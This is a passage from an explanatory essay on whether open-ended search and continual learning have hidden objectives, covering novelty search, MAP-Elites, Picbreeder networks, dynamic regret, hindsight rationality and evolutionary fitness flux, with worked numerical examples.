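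Calling novelty an objective in this sense hides an important difference. A search for a robot that reaches the exit can stop once it finds one, but a search for new behaviour has no particular endpoint. In the podcast interview *BI 086 Ken Stanley* (Brain Inspired, 2020), Stanley describes human invention as a tree of discoveries that "isn't heading anywhere in particular". Asked whether evolution is "motivated" to explore, he calls this a matter of interpretation and says the real question is which mechanisms make a process diverge.

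In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman argue that a search can have no objective and still not be random. Novelty search did far better than random selection in the hard maze, which supports their claim.

Lehman and Stanley add a more general argument that endless innovation can't have a single fixed goal. If the goal is deceptive, the search gets stuck, and otherwise it reaches the goal and innovation stops. This assumes that a goal is something a search can reach, which isn't true of the reward in the insatiable bandit. The argument therefore applies to fixed goals that can be reached, but not to fixed objective functions in general.

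The reply to Stanley is that the rule for scoring novelty never changes. A behaviour's score changes during the run only because the stored behaviours do. If we treat the score as a function of both the behaviour being scored and the stored behaviours, that function is fixed before the run.

Hertzmann (2022) makes a related criticism in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*. He finds it hard to turn open-ended search into an algorithm distinct from optimisation. He says novelty search, when applied to path planning, is essentially a variant of the rapidly exploring random tree. That standard robotics method grows a tree of reachable positions by repeatedly picking a random point and extending the nearest branch towards it.

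Following a fixed rule doesn't by itself show that the search has a hidden objective. The line of rock-paper-scissors learners also follows a fixed rule ("beat the last player") and doesn't improve at anything. We need to know whether the archive as a whole gets better at something as the search goes on.

### Covering a line

Suppose every behaviour is a number from 0 to 1, the archive starts with only 0, and k is 1, so novelty is the distance to the nearest archived behaviour. Suppose also that in each round the search finds the most novel possible behaviour and adds it to the archive.

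| Pick | Novelty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |

The next four picks are the midpoints of the remaining gaps, each with a novelty of 0.125, and so on. Computer scientists know this as a greedy method for covering a space evenly. It improves the archive's covering radius, which is the distance from the worst-covered behaviour to its nearest archived neighbour. The most novel behaviour is the worst-covered one, so its novelty equals the covering radius. Adding that behaviour to the archive either reduces the radius or leaves it the same.

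The covering radius is therefore a Lyapunov function for this idealised search. It depends only on the archive and we can define it before the run, so it is an outer objective in a much stronger sense than "beat the last player".

The greedy method is also reasonably good at minimising the radius. With two points, 0 and 1, the radius is 0.5, whereas the best pair, 0.25 and 0.75, has a radius of 0.25. The greedy radius is never more than twice the best possible one. If an archive of n behaviours has radius r, then those behaviours and the next pick are n + 1 points that are all at least r apart. In any other set of n behaviours, one member must be the nearest to two of these points. Since the two points are at least r apart, that member is at least r ÷ 2 from one of them.

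This description passes the working test for being informative. For example, if someone deletes 0.5 from an archive of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, we can predict that the next pick will be 0.5 again.

The search can also end. If behaviours join the archive only when their novelty exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.1, the archive stops growing after nine entries, because the largest remaining novelty is then 0.0625.

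### How far the example carries over

In practice, the algorithm changes a neural network at random and then observes what the new network does, so it can't pick the most novel behaviour directly. Random changes may produce some behaviours far more often than others. Suppose a candidate's genome is a number g between 0 and 1, and its behaviour is g². Half of all randomly chosen genomes then produce behaviours below 0.25, although those behaviours make up only a quarter of the range.

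Novelty search counteracts this bias, because common behaviours soon stop scoring well. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) cites a 2019 paper by Doncieux and colleagues for the finding that novelty search tends towards a uniform sampling of the behaviour space. So the real algorithm does seem to spread its search evenly over behaviours, which was the example's main lesson.

According to *BR-NS* (2021), earlier comparisons seem to show that scoring novelty against an archive gives more uniform coverage than scoring it against the current population alone. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that a key effect of the archive is to counterbalance biases in exploration, including those that arise when behaviour is a nonlinear function of the genome, such as g². An archive can also make backtracking possible,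 which is often desirable, so they don't accept that its role is simply to prevent backtracking.

The outer objective can disappear if the search discards old behaviours. Suppose the archive in the example holds only two behaviours, and each new one replaces the older of the two. Starting from 0 and 1, the search picks 0.5, which replaces 0. It then picks 0, which replaces 1, and then 1, which replaces 0.5. The archive contains 0 and 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Every pick has a novelty of 0.5, but the search makes no progress, like the rock-paper-scissors line.

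A larger but still limited archive may be enough. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the 250 most recent entries in the archive, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But each run ended when a robot reached the goal, so this result doesn't show what would happen over a much longer search.

The exact link with covering also depends on measuring novelty against only one neighbour. With two neighbours and an archive of 0 and 1, every behaviour from 0 to 1 has a novelty of 0.5. For example, 0.3 scores (0.3 + 0.7) ÷ 2, and 0 scores (0 + 1) ÷ 2, so a copy of an old behaviour scores as highly as the midpoint. The rule is still fixed, but it no longer always favours the behaviour that would improve coverage most.

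Whether coverage is even depends on how the designer describes behaviour. In the genome example, if we described a candidate by g rather than g², the candidate halfway between 0 and 1 would be g = 0.5, which we previously labelled 0.25. The same search would then have a different outer objective.

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments show how much this choice can matter. When they recorded robots' positions on a coarse grid of 16 squares, novelty search still usually solved the hard maze, but took about three times as many trials. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route made no significant difference. But when they described each robot only by how close it stopped to the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and one on the right path can be equally far from the goal, so a useful step may not count as new under this description.

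Covering also leaves out some of what novelty search does. "Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable" measures whether a candidate's mutated offspring spread widely and evenly over the possible behaviours. In the experiments, the search kept producing candidates whose offspring spread this way long after it had reached the limits of the behaviour space. The paper suggests that this happens because of how the novelty score keeps changing. The covering radius describes only the archive, so it can't distinguish between two candidates that behave identically but have very different offspring.

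### When there are no outer walls

Everything so far assumes a limited range of behaviours. If behaviours can be any number from 0 upwards, there is no most novel one, because a larger number is always further away. If the search starts at 0 and each new behaviour can be at most 1 away from some earlier one, it picks 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a novelty of 1. It never goes back to 0.5, where the novelty is only 0.5.

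The search now moves outwards instead of filling in a space. It can't approach a uniform sampling of the whole space, because an infinite line has no uniform distribution. The covering radius is infinite at every step, so it can't measure progress. We could use the largest number reached instead, which makes the search much like the agent that writes ever larger whole numbers.

Lehman and Stanley tested something similar by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, which let robots wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 out of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 out of 100 for rewarding closeness to the goal. A robot could score well by stopping somewhere new outside, without learning anything about the maze. Much of novelty search's success in the closed maze therefore came from the walls, which limited how many new places a robot could stop.

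An unlimited space can still encourage useful abilities. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* cites earlier work showing that in unbounded environments, lineages whose offspring vary widely tend to move into more niches than their competitors. But endless novelty may have little value to an observer. Lehman and Stanley admit that even in a closed maze, a search could keep finding slightly different stopping points forever, and that people would find this underwhelming. An observer who understood how the robots spread out would also have little left to learn, so the search wouldn't be open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define it.

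### Two explicit outer objectives

Some algorithms that look for variety have a much more obvious outer objective. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the behaviour space into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. For a walking robot, a cell might contain ways of walking that use the left leg about 60% of the time. The algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, alters it, and measures the result's behaviour and performance. It stores the new candidate in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or if the new candidate performs better than the candidate already there.

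Researchers often measure the whole collection by its quality-diversity score, which adds up the performance of the best candidate in every filled cell. Suppose two of four cells contain candidates that score 3 and 5, and the others are empty, so the total is 8. A new candidate that scores 4 would add 4 to the total in an empty cell, 1 in the cell with the 3, and nothing in the cell with the 5. A candidate's value depends on what is already stored, as in novelty search, but the quality-diversity score is a fixed function of the collection. If performance can't be negative, the score never falls during a run, because a candidate is only replaced by a better one.

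MAP-Elites is a good example of current objectives changing under a fixed outer objective. The fixed objective also limits the process. If there are finitely many cells and performance has a maximum, total performance across the cells has a maximum too, so the process has an endpoint. MAP-Elites can discover surprising candidates, but it can't add a new kind of behaviour to its predefined grid.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress comes closer to an objective for endless discovery. An agent stores everything it has observed and tries to find shorter ways to encode it. Write C(h) for the number of bits it needs to encode its history h. When the agent improves its encoding, its reward is

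C(h) before learning − C(h) after learning

A long string of alternating zeros and ones might take 1,000 bits to store digit by digit, but 20 bits once the agent notices the pattern. The agent would earn a reward of 980 for noticing the pattern and nothing for looking at the string again. It also earns nothing for random noise, because it can't find a shorter encoding for it, so it has no incentive to keep watching the noisy television.

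For a fixed history, the rewards add up to the length of the first encoding minus the length of the last one. The agent in the example can therefore never earn more than 1,000 from its string. To earn more, it has to find new observations that it can learn to compress further. In a sufficiently rich world, the search might never end, even though the rule stays the same.

The outer objective here is explicit, but it ranks experiences only relative to what the agent already knows. The same book might earn one agent a large reward and another agent nothing. We can predict from this rule that an agent will lose interest in things once it has understood them, but to predict where it will go next, we also need to know its current encoding and which patterns it can find. Similarly, we can predict from the covering radius that novelty search will spread out, but not which neural network will first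 reach a particular corner.

### Do creators have a goal?

Stanley and Lehman also use examples from human creativity, such as Elvis Presley, whose distinctive sound came from playing around in a studio rather than from a plan. They take this to show that having no objective can lead to great discoveries.

Hertzmann disagrees, arguing that Elvis and his band did have an objective, which was to record a good song, but that it was much less specific than the objectives in ordinary optimisation problems. Another of his examples is the Beatles in January 1969, when they had only a few weeks to write and record an album. Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar until a melody emerged, which became "Get Back". The band considered for a time making it a protest song about immigration policy. If they had, listeners would probably have assumed that the message came first.

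Hertzmann, who also paints, describes a similar experience. He set out to make a realistic watercolour of a building in Oxford, became frustrated, and added ink outlines partway through. The result was neither accurate nor in the style he had intended, but he liked it. His current objective changed from realism to something else, while the outer objective, to make a good painting, stayed the same.

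This account fits much creative work better than the claim that there was no objective. If someone had interrupted the Beatles, they would presumably have gone back to working on songs, and we can predict that they would have dropped a tune they all disliked. But "a good song" is a weak basis for stronger predictions, because it doesn't specify which songs count as good. If we decide that only after hearing the song, the objective is like the coin function, which gives its highest value to whatever happened.

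Hertzmann seems aware of the difficulty. He proposes treating vague goals as underspecified optimisation problems, in which choices such as style are part of the search. He also proposes using models of human perception to approximate how people would judge the result. If a programmer fixed such a model before the run, it would be an outer objective that we could test. But an artist's taste may develop during the work, and a fixed model would then describe the artist's aims less and less accurately.

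Stanley could accept most of this, because a vague aim such as making something good doesn't point to a particular result and so isn't a destination in his sense. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "objective", but it has practical consequences. If Hertzmann is right, a programmer should try to model the judgement that creators use, whereas Stanley holds that trying to measure progress towards a chosen result can prevent people from finding it.

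### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people could breed pictures much as they breed dogs. It showed a user 15 pictures, the user chose one or more favourites, and the program produced 15 altered versions. Users could publish their pictures, and other users could continue breeding from them. The site as a whole had no goal beyond its users' different tastes.

The resulting pictures included recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars. But Lehman and Stanley report that the close ancestors of such pictures mostly looked like something else, and that users who tried to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated. An ancestor of the car, for example, survived because someone liked it for reasons unrelated to cars.

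*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining* (2012) describes an experiment with a picture of a skull that users had bred with an evolutionary algorithm in 74 generations. Brian Woolley and Stanley gave the same algorithm the skull as a target and scored each picture by how well it matched. In 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each, the algorithm never reproduced the skull.

This is an example of deception, but it isn't a fair comparison of searching with and without an objective. The researchers chose the skull because users had already found it. Nobody knows how many other recognisable pictures the users missed, so the experiment doesn't show that free browsing is a good way to find a skull when you want one. The users also had human vision and ideas about what is interesting, while the automated runs had only a measure of similarity.

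We could say that the users were optimising for interesting pictures. That aim is short enough, and we could have stated it in advance. But it is imprecise, because different users liked different things and a picture's appeal depended partly on what people had seen before. It would be much more precise to say that the users were looking for a skull, but that is false. If an early ancestor of the skull had been lost, we would have no reason to expect users to reach a skull another way.

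### The same picture from two kinds of search

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) ask whether the way a network was found affects how it works inside. Each Picbreeder picture comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. The picture covers every possible input, so it shows everything the network does. The output of each neuron inside the network can also be drawn as a picture, so people can see how the network builds its result.

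Kumar and colleagues took three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rearranged each one into standard layers without changing what it computes, because gradient descent had failed to reproduce the skull on the original, irregular network. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel.

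The trained networks drew pictures that looked the same as the originals, but they worked very differently inside. In the Picbreeder skull network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and continues through later ones, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

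Changing one weight at a time also shows a difference between the Picbreeder networks and the trained ones. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and changing one weight in the apple network swings the stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

A tidy representation can look messy if it is spread across many neurons, so the difference might have come from how the researchers examined the networks. Kumar and colleagues therefore separated the signals in each layer in another way, and also changed weights in random combinations, but the contrast remained. They found fractured representations again when they trained networks with ReLU, a more common type of neuron.

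The two skull networks match the skull almost equally well, so an objective that measures only that match can't explain why one is orderly and the other isn't. Their histories offer a better explanation. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of its lineage, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures built on that symmetry. Gradient descent trained the other network to match the skull from the start, and nothing in that objective favoured learning symmetry first.

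The experiment does not show that the absence of an objective caused the difference, because the Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, and people who liked symmetry chose which ones survived. Kumar and colleagues try to separate these causes by citing Woolley and Stanley. When the same growing networks evolved towards a fixed target picture, they ended up with more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder versions, which suggests that growth alone is not enough to explain the difference. But that comparison can't include the skull, since the automated runs never reproduced it, and a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured.

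The sample is also only three pictures, all of them Picbreeder successes, and Kumar and colleagues judge whether a network is orderly largely by looking at it. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, although they say their examples are representative and have published the full set. They don't claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks, and they accept that using gradient descent differently, for instance in a search for novelty, might avoid the problem.

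It is much less certain that the finding extends to large models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for different things. GPT-4 got both right. More data might have unified the two skills, or, as they argue, it might only have hidden the gap, as in the trained skull network, which makes no visible mistakes. Their explanation is possible, but it means good performance can't count against their hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model. They also concede that training on many skulls instead of one might be enough to produce an orderly network, and leave this for future work.

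*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two networks can produce the same normal outputs yet respond differently when someone intervenes on their parts. A defender of fixed objectives could reply that a designer could reward a network for responding well to such interventions, for example by keeping the skull symmetric when its weights change. The trained networks never had such an objective, so the experiment didn't test whether one would have worked. But the designer would need to know in advance that symmetry was worth preserving, whereas the Picbreeder users came across it before anyone had a skull in mind.

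## How can a learner be judged when its objective keeps changing?

Novelty search changes its own current objective as it runs, but other learners face objectives that change for reasons they can't influence. A program that forecasts electricity demand faces new weather every day and new appliances every year, so the settings that suit January may be poor by July. We need a way to judge such a program over its whole run, rather than by how close it ends up to the best settings, because the best settings keep changing.

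### Regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. In each round t, the learner makes a choice xₜ, then sees a loss function fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). The theory assumes very little about where the loss functions come from. In a 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts this with the statistical approach, which assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a finished model can be judged by how well it would do on average. If the data can come from anywhere, there is no such average, so researchers add up the losses the learner incurred.

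That total is hard to interpret alone, because some sequences are harder than others. A weather forecaster who is wrong by two degrees a day may be doing well in a stormy spring but badly in a settled summer. Regret allows for this by subtracting what some comparator would have paid on the same sequence. Static regret uses the best fixed choice:

static regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min over u of Σ fₜ(u)

Dynamic regret uses a comparator that may also change from round to round:

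dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

Researchers still use both static and dynamic regret. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) treats static regret as the special case of dynamic regret in which the comparator stays fixed.

No learner can keep its dynamic regret low on every sequence. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round whether the target is 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. The learner's best choice is always ½, which gives a loss of ¼ per round, while a comparator that matched the target every time would have no loss. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) states more generally that regret can't always grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so any guarantee has to depend on how much the comparator or the loss functions change.

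The most common measure of this change is the path length, P, which is 1 plus the total distance that the comparator moves. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives a standard bound for online gradient descent, in which the learner takes one step down the slope of the latest loss function in each round:

dynamic regret ≤ 5D²P ÷ 2η + ηTG² ÷ 2

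Here η is the step size, T is the number of rounds, D is the greatest distance between any two choices, or 1 if that distance is less than 1, and G is the steepest possible slope. The loss functions must be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Larger steps reduce the first term, which is the penalty for following the comparator, but increase the second.

With the best step size, the bound becomes DG√(5PT). The bound on regret per round shrinks towards zero over a longer run if the comparator's total movement is limited, but stops shrinking if the comparator moves by the same amount every round, because P then grows in proportion to T. The best step size also depends on P, which the designer may not know. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) describes a later algorithm, Ader, as optimal in how its regret grows with T and P.

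### A moving target

Suppose the loss in round t is (x − 0.01t)², so the best choice starts near 0 and moves up by 0.01 each round. A learner starts at 0 and uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The slope is 2(x − 0.01t), so each step closes one fifth of the gap between the learner and the target, and then the target moves on. A gap of g therefore becomes

0.8g + 0.01

which leaves the gap unchanged when g is 0.05. The learner settles 0.05 behind the target and pays 0.0025 a round, or about 2.5 over 1,000 rounds. A comparator that is always on target pays nothing, so the learner's dynamic regret is also about 2.5.

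The best fixed choice is 5.005, halfway along the target's path. Its loss averages about 8.3 a round and totals 8,333, so the learner's static regret is about −8,331.

A much worse learner could also beat the fixed choice. One that plays 0 for the first 280 rounds, and then always plays where the target was 280 rounds earlier, never loses more than 7.84 in a round. Static regret is a useful measure if some fixed choice would do well throughout the run. When the best choice moves this far, beating a fixed choice shows only that the learner does better than it would by never moving.

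The standard bound isn't very informative here either. If we restrict x to between 0 and 10, D is 10 and G is 20, and the bound allows a dynamic regret of over 47,000. It covers every sequence of convex losses with those limits, most of which are harder than this one. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) reports a tighter bound for smooth losses that curve enough, using an algorithm called online multiple gradient descent. The algorithm's dynamic regret is at most of the order of the path length or the sum of the squared movements, whichever is smaller. In the moving-target example, the squared movements add up to about 0.1, and the learner's regret is about 25 times that. If the target moved twice as fast, the gap would double and the regret would be four times as large.

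Predictable change need not cause any loss, because a learner that knew the target's speed could match it by adding 0.01 to its choice every round. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* describes dynamic mirror descent, a method Hall and Willett proposed in 2013 that uses a model of how the comparator moves. Its regret bound depends on how far the comparator departs from the model, so the bound can be much lower than the standard one if the model is good.

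We also have to decide how demanding the comparator should be. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) distinguishes "universal" dynamic regret, which allows any sequence of comparators, from "worst-case" dynamic regret, which always uses the best choice in each round. Suppose a learner estimates a room's temperature from a thermometer with random errors, and its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the next reading. The best choice in each round is that reading, errors included, so worst-case regret penalises the learner for failing to predict noise, and a comparator that follows the real temperature is fairer.

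If learners face the same sequence of losses, the choice of comparator doesn't affect their ranking. Each learner's regret is its total loss minus the comparator's, which is the same for every learner, so the learner with the lowest total loss also has the lowest regret. Total loss is therefore a fixed outer objective, although the loss functions that determine it arrive one at a time.

Describing the gradient learner as following the target also passes the working test. If someone moved x by 10, the gap would return to within 0.01 of its usual size after about 31 rounds. Flint's definition needs a small extension to cover this, because the state the learner returns to is moving.

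### Learning as adaptation

After about 20 rounds, the learner in this example hardly improves. Its loss is about the same in round 1,000 as in round 100. But it would soon do badly if it stopped learning.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that their field has paid too little attention to open-ended learning. They call the usual view, in which an agent can stop learning once it has found a good policy, "learning as finding a solution". This view follows naturally from the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, in which fixed rules govern the rewards and next states that follow each state and action. Every such process has at least one optimal policy, so researchers ask whether an agent will find one and how quickly.

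Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest treating learning as adaptation, and studying agents that keep improving rather than agents that solve a particular problem. Their proposal removes the endpoint of learning but is compatible with a fixed reward function. They quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which explains that an agent can always try to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum.

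They leave open how to measure such an agent's progress and whether standard tools such as regret still apply. Dynamic regret is easy to apply in the moving-target example. But the learner in that example adapts in every round without getting any better, so a measure of improvement would miss what makes it useful.

### Hindsight rationality

Dynamic regret is harder to use when the learner's choices affect the situations it meets later, because two agents in the same environment may then face quite different sequences of losses. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) proposes a measure for such cases.

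Bowling and Elelimy replace the Markov decision process with a "history process", in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far and on the agent's latest action. The agent may never be able to return to an earlier situation. They point out that someone reading their sentence can never return to the state they were in before reading it. Each history therefore starts a new "world", made up of everything that could follow from it.

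The agent has a learning rule σ, which uses its history to pick a policy. A deviation φ is a systematic change to those picks, such as "whatever policy the rule picked, use policy π instead". The deviation regret measures how much the agent would have gained from making this change in the worlds it actually reached:

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Σᵢ γ^(i−t) rᵢ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Σᵢ γ^(i−t) rᵢ | σ, hₜ] )

hₜ is the history at time t, and rᵢ is the reward at step i. The inner sums run from i = t to t + H, where H is large enough that later rewards make little difference. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The first expectation is what the agent would receive from time t onward with the deviation, and the second is what it would receive without it.

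An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to zero, whatever the environment. For example, if the set contains every deviation that switches to a fixed policy, the agent must do about as well as every fixed policy, averaged over the worlds it has reached. Bowling and Elelimy say this would require continual learning if we assume nothing more about the environment.

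We can't observe what the agent would have earned under a deviation it didn't make, but Bowling and Elelimy argue that we can estimate it if the agent sometimes takes the actions the deviation would have chosen. Suppose the deviation always takes a certain action, and the agent takes it with probability 0.2. If we multiply the reward by five whenever the agent takes that action, and count it as zero otherwise, the estimate is right on average. They add that the learning rule has to be random enough for this to work well. The estimates can still vary a great deal over longer periods. If the same probability applies at each of five steps, the agent matches the deviation at all five only about once in 3,125 attempts, and we have to multiply that reward by 3,125.

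Another objection is that the deviation would have led to a different sequence of worlds. An alternative measure, policy regret, lets the deviation affect which worlds occur, but estimating it requires the kind of knowledge the agent lacks. Bowling and Elelimy instead keep the agent's actual worlds as the starting points. They quote earlier researchers who said that a similar measure "does not admit any natural interpretation" when the environment responds to the learner, but reply that the measure clearly shows how much the agent would prefer to have made the change in the worlds where it found itself. They also note that in some settings, keeping this kind of regret low keeps policy regret low too.

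This seems a good answer as far as meaning is concerned, but they concede that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Suppose two agents start in front of a pair of one-way doors. The best policy earns 1 a step behind the left door and 10 a step behind the right. The first agent goes left and earns 1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, going right would have been worth 90 more at the start. But the agent faces the doors only once, so this mistake adds 0.09 to its average regret over 1,000 steps, and it adds no regret after that because it can't do any better behind the left door. The second agent goes right and earns 8 a step. The best policy would be worth 20 more in every world it reaches, so its average regret is 20. The first agent has much lower regret, although the second earns eight times as much.

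Bowling and Elelimy accept that an intuitive ranking of all agents doesn't seem possible on this basis, though a partial ranking might be possible. They recommend using the measure to judge whether an agent is adapting effectively, but say benchmarks may still need to compare expected rewards.

Behdin and colleagues recommend deviation regret for systems that keep learning while in use. They point out that average reward is a sound measure only if the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, a condition that irreversible failures and shutdowns can break. This criticism is fair, but deviation regret almost ignores the irreversible failure in the doors example. It therefore works better as an addition to measures of reward than as a replacement.

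Companies can sometimes compare learners more directly. Behdin and colleagues describe how Lyft tested its matching system with "switchback" experiments, which alternate between two policies in the live service. Both policies then run in much the same city and season, although each starts with the drivers where the other left them.

Bowling and Elelimy give up the optimal policy but keep the reward function fixed. They assume that the agent's goal is a preference over histories that satisfies a set of axioms, so one reward function can represent it.

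The reward can even depend on an instruction that changes, if the agent observes it. For example, a robot might earn a reward for carrying boxes when a light is green and for sweeping when it is red. The robot's current objective changes with the light, but the reward function covers both cases from the start. This works only if the designer has anticipated every instruction.

Some goals may not fit any single reward function. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan explain that one of the axioms requires a definite preference between every pair of outcomes, but someone may be unable to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast, or happiness with justice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan accept that reward is a useful way to describe goals, but recommend that researchers recognise its limits and consider alternatives.

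### Adaptation without rising fitness

Biologists also study how organisms adapt to changes they don't control. *Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories* gives the example of moths during the Industrial Revolution. Smoke darkened the moths' surroundings, so dark moths were better hidden and became more common. Pale moths returned when pollution fell. Researchers call a fitness landscape that changes over time a "fitness seascape", a term that *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* credits to David Merrell.

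The physicists Mustonen and Lässig (2009), in *From fitness landscapes to seascapes*, use this idea to separate adaptation from repair. On a fixed landscape, harmful mutations sometimes spread through a population by chance, and beneficial ones later undo the damage. In the long run, beneficial and harmful changes of the same size occur equally often. If selection keeps changing, beneficial changes outnumber harmful ones, and Mustonen and Lässig count only this surplus as adaptation. They found that certain regulatory sites in yeast were consistent with repair alone, but the genome of the fruit fly *Drosophila* showed a surplus.

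Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, measure adaptation by adding up the effects of selection along a population's history:

Φ = Σ s(xᵢ, tᵢ) Δxᵢ

Here x is the share of the population that carries a mutation, s is the growth-rate advantage the mutation gives at that moment, and Δx is the change in its share. The total, Φ, is the cumulative fitness flux.

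Suppose dark moths have an advantage of 0.02 in smoky air. Their spread from 0% to 100% of the population adds 0.02 to the flux. The air then clears, and pale moths gain an advantage of 0.02 and replace the dark ones, which adds another 0.02. The total is 0.04, although the population is back where it started. If the air had stayed smoky, the return to pale moths would have contributed −0.02 and the total would be zero.

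On a fixed landscape, the flux is the difference in fitness between the start and the end. This is not true on a seascape, or when strategies beat each other in a cycle. One lap of rock-paper-scissors adds to the flux at every step even though it ends where it began, like the 2π of apparent improvement in the disc game.

Mustonen and Lässig prove that

⟨exp(−NΦ + ΔH)⟩ = 1

where N is the effective population size and the angle brackets mean an average over all the histories that could have occurred. H compares how likely the population's current state is with how likely it would be under mutation and chance alone, and ΔH is the change in H between the start and the end. Since the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, it follows that

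N⟨Φ⟩ ≥ ⟨ΔH⟩

If the probabilities of the states are constant, the right-hand side is zero, so the average flux can't be negative. It is zero when beneficial and harmful changes balance exactly, and positive if selection keeps disturbing that balance.

This guarantee applies to averages, so a particular population's flux can be negative by chance. Even the average can be negative for a time if conditions aren't settled. In one set of simulations, Mustonen and Lässig halved the population size and later restored it. The flux was negative during the decline, but the gain during the recovery was larger. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* points out that the original proof also assumes that mutation and chance alone would reach an equilibrium. It adds that the flux falls to zero once a population has adapted to stable conditions, even though selection still has to maintain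 those adaptations.

Flux can be positive even when average fitness isn't rising. For example, we can treat the moving-target learner as a population whose fitness is −(x − 0.01t)². Once the gap settles at 0.05, the slope of the fitness function is 0.1 and the learner moves by 0.01 in each round, which adds 0.001 to the flux. After 1,000 rounds the flux is about 1, but fitness is still −0.0025 because the target's movement cancels each gain.

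A constant average can also hide adaptation when two species evolve against each other. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* considers how strongly antibodies bind to a virus. If the average binding strength stays constant, either nothing is adapting or both sides are adapting quickly and cancelling each other out. To tell these cases apart, the paper isolates the change in a population's average fitness that comes from its own adaptation.

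We also can't use the flux to decide which of two learners is better. If we reduce the step size in the moving-target example from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap settles at 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.25 a round. The slope is now 1, so the flux also rises, from 0.001 to 0.01 a round. The slower learner has the higher flux because it always has more to gain from each movement. *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) uses the flux together with an "adaptive load", the fitness a population loses by lagging behind the peak. The load corresponds to the learner's loss, so comparing loads correctly identifies the slower learner as worse.

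Mustonen and Lässig call the growth of cumulative flux an almost universal principle of evolution. But the flux isn't a hidden objective for a population on a seascape, because it depends on the route the population takes as well as on its state. The moths end with the same genes they started with but a higher flux, so the flux isn't a Lyapunov function.

The guarantee also doesn't mean a population can keep up with every change. Mustonen and Lässig explain that if selection reverses several times while a mutation is still spreading, the mutation's success depends little on whether it is useful. The population is then in much the same position as the learner whose target depends on a coin flip.

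### Measuring continued learning

Researchers often test continual learners on a finite list of tasks. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measures. Average performance is an agent's mean score on all the tasks it has met so far. Forgetting is the drop in its score on a task between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole list. If an agent scores 0.9 on a maze just after training on it and 0.5 at the end of the list, its forgetting for that maze is 0.4. Forward transfer compares how quickly an agent learns each task with how quickly a similar agent learns it if it trains only on that task.

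These measures make sense only if old tasks still matter, as they do for an agent that may return to any of ten mazes. The moving-target learner doesn't need to remember where the target was 500 rounds ago. Also, once someone has chosen the list of tasks, final average performance is a fixed outer objective with a known maximum, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could keep adapting after the list ends.

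Interactivity, the fixed objective that Lewandowski and colleagues gave their agents, is a more direct measure of the ability to keep adapting. Its general definition is

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, either from nothing or with its past behaviour as an input. The score is high if the future is complicated but the past makes it much easier to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues compare this with the two conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for open-endedness, novelty and learnability.

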